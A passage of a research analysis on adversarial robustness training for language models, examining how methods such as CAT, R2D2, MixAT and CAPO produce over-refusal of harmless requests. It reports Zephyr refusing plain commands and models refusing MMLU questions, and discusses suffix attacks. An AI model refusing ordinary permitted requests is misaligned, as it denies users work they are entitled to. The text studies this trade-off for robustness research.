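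The results also vary widely with the random seed. Three runs of the half-and-half version with different seeds answered 62.8%, 74.0% and 88.4% of the harmless requests, although all three had the same share of broken requests. The 48-point gap between perturbed paraphrases and perturbed originals is larger than this spread, but it compares only one run of each.

The form of a request can affect whether a model refuses it. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that the Zephyr model with R2D2 training refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" The harmful requests in its training data were mostly commands. R2D2 doesn't perturb embeddings, so over-refusal can arise without embedding perturbation.

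The strength of the training matters too. *MixAT* multiplied the weight changes from training by factors between 0 and 1.5. Above 1, the model lost much of its usefulness because it refused too often, even though the radius had not changed. Fu and Wang changed only the thresholds that limit CAT's toward and away losses, which raised Vicuna's win rate from 23.6% to 36.7% but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's from 52.5% to 45.7%.

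Xhonneux and colleagues varied the radius when training Gemma with CAPO, but their main text and appendix conflict. In the main text, they report that larger radii made the model more resistant to attack and less useful. In the appendix, as the radius grew from 0.0125 to 0.1, the MMLU score rose from 0 to 0.39 and the loss of the suffix attack fell from 14.9 to nearly 0, meaning the attack became easier. The main text's version better fits the usual trade-off between robustness and usefulness.

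MMLU without the chat template doesn't measure refusals in conversation, so even a clear result would not settle the question. When Xhonneux and colleagues put 5,700 MMLU questions to Zephyr with the template, the original model refused none, the CAT model 217 and the R2D2 model 308. They did not repeat this count at different radii. The experiments with MixAT and ER-CAT each used a single radius, and WARDEN used the radii of its base methods. None of these experiments shows how much over-refusal comes from perturbations that change what a request means.
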